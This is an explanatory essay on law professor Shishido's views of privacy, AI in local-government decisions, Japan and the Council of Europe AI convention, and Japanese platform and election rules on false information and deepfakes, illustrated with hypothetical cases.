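Many Japanese constitutional scholars understand privacy as a right to control information about oneself, and consent is the usual way to exercise it. Shishido treats consent as one method among several. At the 2022 symposium he described "information banks", businesses that manage a person's data and pass it to others on that person's behalf. He thought people could trust such a business if it acted on their real wishes and returned the benefit to them. An internal ethics board and an outside certification body would check that it did not betray them.

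He also said that the public value of medical research does not entitle researchers to use participants' data however they like. He wanted a system for managing consent, combined with a review of each purpose and a secure place to work with the data.

His November 2024 opinion uses the phrase "freedom through data", which his June 2025 opinion comes close to explaining. He argues there that people should be able to use data to realise their rights and interests, either directly or through people and procedures they trust. On this view, self-determination includes choosing whom to rely on. For example, a patient whose past records help a doctor choose the right drug receives a benefit that secrecy alone could not provide.

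The statistical-use exception only partly fits that idea. The patient in the hospital example did not choose the software company and may never benefit from the model. The patient can trust only the procedure, so the case for the exception depends on how well the Commission enforces it.

The opinions do not mention profiling, the use of data to predict or judge a person's behaviour, by name. The closest passage is in *デジタル臨時行政調査会（第7回）における意見*, a May 2023 opinion for an earlier government panel on digital reform. In it, Shishido (2023) warned that faster digital services would also magnify errors and discrimination. He asked the government to plan for governance and audits to deal with discrimination by automated decisions, and to work urgently on liability for harm involving AI.

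During the pandemic, the health ministry asked Yahoo for statistical information that combined users' searches with their locations, hoping to find hidden clusters of infection. Shishido told the symposium that some officials had apparently assumed Yahoo would naturally hand it over because statistics raised no problem under the personal data law. He was concerned that companies were building up data governance while the government fell behind.

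### Benefits "because the AI said so"

The government's weakness in this area matters more once officials use AI to make decisions. At the 2023 panel, recorded by Kim and colleagues, Shishido said that local governments had fewer staff and more work, and only some could still plan ahead. The others might adopt a system without understanding it. An official would then give one person a benefit, refuse another, and explain that the AI had said so. He compared this to obeying an oracle and called it very dangerous.

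Suppose a city refuses a mother's application for help with rent because a system counted last year's income, and she has since lost her job. She could correct the mistake with one document if the official told her the reason. But if the official knows only that the system gave her a low score, she doesn't know what to contest, and neither the official nor the city can tell whether the system has made the same mistake with other families.

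Shishido advised starting from what the office needs. Staff may want to know what will happen to a family in three months or three years so they can offer support in time, but lack the people or information to work it out. They can then ask developers for help with that specific problem. His December 2023 opinion similarly proposed listing the gaps in public services from the residents' point of view before asking which ones technology could fill.

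In May 2023 Shishido wrote that putting applications and notices online would not make a procedure truly digital until the government also considered the role of AI in the decision itself. He was not arguing for keeping AI out of official decisions.

At the panel, he insisted that an office needs a human point of contact at the end, however much AI it uses. Somebody has to be able to confirm that the owner of a digital account exists and is the person the office has in mind. A telephone call might be enough. Local governments, welfare councils and even parent-teacher associations help keep such contact possible, and he thought these ties would need more care as the technology advanced. But confirming the mother's identity is a limited safeguard, because she would also need someone with the authority to reconsider her application.

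### A human official or a trustworthy system

The panel disagreed about what people want from local officials. Kim had been astonished that moving house in Tokyo required him to deregister at one ward office and register at another, both in person. In South Korea he could have done everything online, but he said older Koreans struggled with the website and officials spent their time teaching them to use it. He doubted that Japanese residents would accept AI in place of local officials. He thought they valued being able to entrust a problem to a person who takes it seriously, a fiduciary relationship he also saw in medicine and law. He suggested that Japan's message to the world might be an explanation of why AI does not work.

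Toriumi asked which part of this service required a human, and thought the answer depended entirely on reliability. If residents want patient, detailed explanations, he suggested, a face on a screen might be enough. He pointed to airport gates that compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph. People don't insist on an officer there because the gates are quick and they trust them.

Shishido thought that Japanese people expected too much personal loyalty from too many workers, including mobile phone shop staff and railway employees, and that this was why they got angry when a train stopped. He leaned towards Toriumi's view, except in any area that only a human could fill. He also reminded Kim that towns were turning to AI because they could no longer maintain their services. The alternative was to hire more officials.

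The airport gate is a weaker example than it looks, because an officer is usually nearby when the machine fails to recognise a traveller, and that is part of why people trust the gate. A benefits office could work the same way, with a system for routine cases and an official for disputed results. This would meet much of Kim's concern without requiring a human at every counter, but only if the city keeps enough experienced staff to overrule the system.

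### The Council of Europe convention

In April 2024 Shishido complained that the government's progress on securing the rule of law, human rights and democratic accountability in its own use of AI was unclear compared with its progress on other digital reforms. That November he said Japan urgently needed a policy on the use of AI by national and local government if it was to join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Japan had taken part in the negotiations as an observer.

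According to a summary by Japan's Foreign Ministry, the convention applies to AI activities by public bodies and by private parties acting for them. For other private activities, each country can apply its provisions or take other appropriate measures. A country that mostly steers companies through guidelines therefore has some discretion over private AI, but less over its own officials' use of AI. It must assess and reduce risks to rights and provide effective remedies and impartial oversight. In the rent case, the city would have to keep relevant records about its system, and the mother would need an authority she could complain to.

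Japan signed on 11 February 2025. Nine days later, in his opinion for the council's ninth meeting, Shishido asked for principles on the proper use of AI across the whole administration. Ministries would then adapt these principles to each field. He presented this as a task for the government as a whole, alongside the AI bill and the revision of the personal data law.

Japan must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by its obligations. The Overheid.nl Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, showed no Japanese ratification in mid-2026. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

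In May 2025 the Japanese government issued guidelines for ministries that buy and use generative AI, with a chief AI officer in each ministry. That December, Shishido (2025) was still asking the government, in *第12回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見*, to examine the rules on data held by national and local bodies, with AI training and use in mind. In July 2026 the minister for digital reform presented a plan to turn the Reform Council into an "AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council" that would lead a review of laws and guidelines on AI. The Digital Agency would take over the council's office in September. The 2025 guidelines are written for ministries' use of generative AI, so a city that scores rent applications with another kind of system would need other rules.

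## False information, online platforms and democracy

The Constitution directly binds a city that uses AI to decide who gets help with rent, but it is harder to apply to political speech online, because private companies decide which posts people see. Article 21 guarantees freedom of speech, press "and all other forms of expression", and also forbids censorship. In a 1984 case about customs inspections, the Supreme Court defined censorship narrowly, as the executive examining material before publication in order to ban what it finds unsuitable. Under this definition, neither a company that deletes a post under its own terms nor an official who asks the company to delete a post that has already appeared is censoring anyone. Both can still silence people, so the general guarantee of free expression matters more here than the ban on censorship.

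At the 2023 panel, recorded by Kim and colleagues, Toriumi explained that platforms recommend whatever people will click on because clicks bring in advertising money. This satisfies everyone in the short term, but over time some users stop seeing political news and others end up believing conspiracy theories. Toriumi and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto had proposed "information health" as a goal, by analogy with people who care about their health and can sometimes refuse the food in front of them. The size of the problem is disputed. In a June 2023 comment to MIC, a business federation pointed out that one of the ministry's own study groups had heard evidence that filter bubbles and echo chambers still had limited effects.

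Generative AI makes false content easy to produce. Ayako Nezu of the Japan Fact-check Center wrote in September 2026 that fake speeches and posters appear in almost every closely watched election. One example from that summer was an image made to look like a campaign poster for Genta Koja, a candidate for governor of Okinawa.

### The panels and the platform law

Shishido has chaired three MIC panels on these problems. The Platform Services Study Group (プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会) dealt largely with online abuse and produced its third report in early 2024. The panel on sound information flows in digital space (デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会) first met in November 2023 and addressed false information more broadly. A smaller successor panel began work in October 2024, and the minutes of its first meeting list Shishido as chair and Yamamoto as deputy. In July 2026, one of the successor panel's working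 groups was consulting on protecting young users.

The study group had the most influence on the removal of illegal posts. About two-thirds of requests for advice from victims of online abuse concerned removal, and victims often could not find out where to send a request to the platform. In a November 2023 draft, a working group proposed that platforms make clear where to send requests, decide on them within a fixed time and give reasons. The third report recommended a limit of about a week, partly because more than 80% of people in a survey would not accept a longer wait for a response. 新経済連盟 (2025), the Japan Association of New Economy, the business federation that had commented in 2023, replied that the survey was not enough evidence for setting a deadline.

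The Diet turned the main proposals into law in May 2024 by amending an older statute on the liability of internet providers. The amended statute, the Information Distribution Platform Act (情報流通プラットフォーム対処法), took effect on 1 April 2025. It applies to large services that the minister designates, and one criterion is an average of 10 million people posting each month. The company must normally tell a victim within seven days whether it will remove a post, though it may refuse to remove it. It must also publish its removal criteria and tell users when it removes their posts and why. Its yearly figures must include the number of posts it removed using AI and the number of moderators who understand Japanese.

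These removal duties cover posts that infringe someone's rights, such as defamatory posts. A false claim that a vaccine contains microchips may not defame anyone, in which case the Act gives no one a right to an answer about it.

The sound-information panel considered this kind of harmful but lawful content. Its members had raised deepfakes, the attention economy and the need to know where content comes from. In its final report of September 2024, the panel pointed to measures short of removal, such as stopping payments to users who post such content or showing their posts to fewer people. None of these measures became a general legal duty.

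Advertising rules also remain mostly voluntary. The successor panel's 2025 draft proposed that MIC monitor how large platforms screen and remove advertisements that impersonate famous people. 新経済連盟 objected that it was unclear which companies this covered. The newspaper publishers' association wanted platforms to spend more on the problem because they profit from automated advertising. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Yusaku Maezawa lost a suit against Meta over fraudulent advertisements that used his name, according to 日本ファクトチェックセンター's *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない* (2026). The court held that Meta had only provided a platform, and took into account that it screened and suspended advertisements.

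The panels' reports are collective documents, and Shishido's own statements are much shorter. His August 2024 slides included points on false information and platform audits but did not propose removing lawful falsehoods. They also quoted a passage of the G7 Hiroshima communiqué that mentions both protection from online harassment, hate and abuse and respect for fundamental freedoms.

### The election law of 2026

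Separate rules for elections came from a cross-party council of legislators, not from Shishido's panels. Debate over the rules began after the 2024 Hyogo governor's election, according to *選挙SNS法案13日成立へ* (竜門, 2026). The Diet passed the law on 13 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 March 2027, in time for that April's local elections.

People who distribute AI-made or AI-altered images and video online for election campaigning will have to disclose the use of AI. The designated platforms will have to reduce the harm from information that could make an election unfair, and publish their results every year. MIC issued a draft guideline in October, which 春夏冬 (2026), in *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案*, describes in detail. The recommended measures include:

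- stopping payments to people who post such information;
- detecting AI-made content and warning viewers, even if the poster has not disclosed it;
- ranking false information lower and official information higher;
- acting against automated mass posting;
- giving candidates a contact point.

Each company chooses its own measures, and the ministry cannot punish it for choosing badly. A company can be penalized only for breaching its reporting duties, and faces a fine of up to 100 million yen if it defies an order to correct its publication.

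### A fake video four days before the vote

Suppose a woman named Sato is running for mayor in April 2027. On the Wednesday evening before a Sunday vote, an anonymous account posts an AI-made video in which she promises a builder a contract for 3 million yen. By morning, 400,000 people have watched it.

The Public Offices Election Act already makes it a crime to publish false or distorted facts about a candidate to stop her winning. The maximum penalty is four years in prison or a fine of one million yen. But police are unlikely to find the video's uploader by Sunday, and if Sato asks the platform on Thursday to remove the video, a reply within the seven-day limit could arrive after the election.

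The company can act sooner, and it is not liable to the poster for removing the video if it has sufficient reason to believe that the post violates her rights. If it is unsure, it can ask the poster to agree to removal. The usual wait for an objection is seven days, but a special rule for candidates shortens it to two. A 2025 industry guide to that rule explains that the poster may sue the company for removing a post, while the candidate may sue it for leaving the post up.

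Sato could also go to court. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an order stopping a magazine from publishing an attack on a man who planned to run for governor of Hokkaido. It held that such orders are not censorship, but allowed them only in exceptional cases, such as when the material is clearly false and would cause serious harm that is very hard to repair. Sato might meet that test, but perhaps not in time to get an order before Sunday.

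Under the new law, the platform could leave the video up with a warning and stop paying the poster. That would be consistent with the draft guideline, and with the sound-information panel's interest in measures short of removal. Small changes to the facts alter the legal position:

| Post | Likely legal position from March 2027 |
|---|---|
| The fake video, from someone who knows it is false and wants Sato to lose | An election offence and probably defamation; the poster must also disclose the use of AI |
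| The same video with a small "made with AI" label | Still potentially an offence if viewers would take the bribe as fact |
| A labelled AI cartoon of Sato swimming in banknotes | Normally lawful satire |
| A repost by a voter who honestly believes the video | Normally not an election offence, but the platform can add a warning |
| A genuine recording of Sato offering the contract | Lawful, even if it costs her the election |

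The hardest task is telling the fake recording from the genuine one, and Sato would call both fake. A platform that removed every video a candidate denied would help dishonest politicians as well as honest ones, so until someone can check the video, the best response may be to warn viewers promptly that it is unverified.

### Indirect censorship or weak rules

A government that cannot order a platform to remove a post may still get it removed by asking. In June 2025, the successor panel's working group examined removal requests from government bodies, including immunity for platforms that comply. An election commission could use such a procedure to get Sato's video removed quickly, but another official could use it against an accurate post that is embarrassing, and a company with immunity would have little reason to refuse. Vague aims add to this risk, and the business federation complained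 in an August 2024 comment that the sound-information panel had not clearly defined "soundness".

The ministry's draft election guideline partly addresses this concern. MIC warns platforms not to remove posts needlessly or discriminate between opinions without justification, and recommends that they tell posters the reasons for any action. It also promises to be cautious before investigating a company's choices. MIC gives no examples of information that makes elections unfair, because companies might treat a list as a request to delete. But companies may also delete too much without examples, so Shishido's 2024 warning about unclear soft law applies here.

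Other critics find the rules too weak. In January 2025, Osaka Prefecture argued that one specialist reviewer per service was too few and asked for action by smaller platforms. The journalist Daisuke Furuta (2026), in *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が確かめるのか*, considers the draft election guideline sensible but notes that outsiders cannot check whether the measures work. Ichiro Aisawa, one of the law's sponsors, had said that legislators left the choice to companies and set no penalties because they wanted to show the greatest possible regard for free expression. Furuta accepts that strict state rules could chill speech.

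His point about data is stronger. During the 2026 Okinawa election, people uploaded 7,819 YouTube videos about the race, and the videos drew about 183 million views. The two main candidates' official accounts received about 1.5% of those views. Of the 100 most-viewed videos, 60 were negative about Denny Tamaki and none were negative about Koja. Six local newspapers and the researcher Yuya Shibuya found this by collecting and watching the videos. The figures do not show how many of the videos were false, and much of the criticism may have been lawful opinion.

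Such research is getting harder. Meta closed its analysis tool CrowdTangle in 2024, and X charges heavily for data. Toriumi had built a tool that showed Twitter users how narrow their sources were, but it stopped working after Twitter became X, and he said restarting it would cost about ten million yen a year. Japan has no equivalent to the EU's legal route for researchers to obtain platform data. Creating one would answer much of Furuta's criticism without giving officials any power over individual posts, and would provide data for the audits Shishido wants.

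### Democratising AI and democratising through AI

Shishido told the 2023 panel that social media should have strengthened ties between people and created new ones, but had turned into something completely different. He called this a failure of the services platforms had provided, and wanted to build better ones. Toriumi objected that social media are very effective at maintaining social ties. He said that changes in society had done more than social media to weaken neighbourhoods, and that social media let someone with an unusual hobby find friends across Japan and feel less alone. He thought people needed new kinds of ties, because a return to the old ones was unrealistic. Shishido agreed that social media had many good sides, and asked how to keep them while removing the bad ones.

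He had already explored what technology might do for politics in *デジタル・デモクラシーがやってくる！* ("Digital Democracy Is Coming!"), a 2020 book with the political scientist Masaki Taniguchi. Its subtitle is a question about whether politics can really stay the same if AI is going to change society.

At the panel, Shishido mentioned two common phrases, "democratising AI" and "democratising through AI", and thought that both had a place. He did not define them there or in his 2024 slides, where they also appear. Democratising AI usually means giving more people access to it, but can also mean giving them a say in how it works. Nakajima had raised this second issue earlier in the discussion, saying that everyone uses search engines but the public has almost no part in designing them. Toriumi replied that voters can still influence technology through legislation.

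Democratising through AI means using it to improve public decisions. Shishido suggested imagining a democracy that uses AI and working backwards from it to see what parliamentary democracy has been missing. In this way, AI could prompt the upgrade of democracy and the rule of law that he hoped for.

Public consultation is one place to try this. A plan like the one behind the AI Promotion Act attracts thousands of comments. Software could group them and show officials a good argument that only three people had made. It could also hide that argument among thousands of AI-generated comments submitted by someone else. People would have more reason to trust the process if the ministry published the comments and its method of grouping them, so that the three people could check how their argument was handled.
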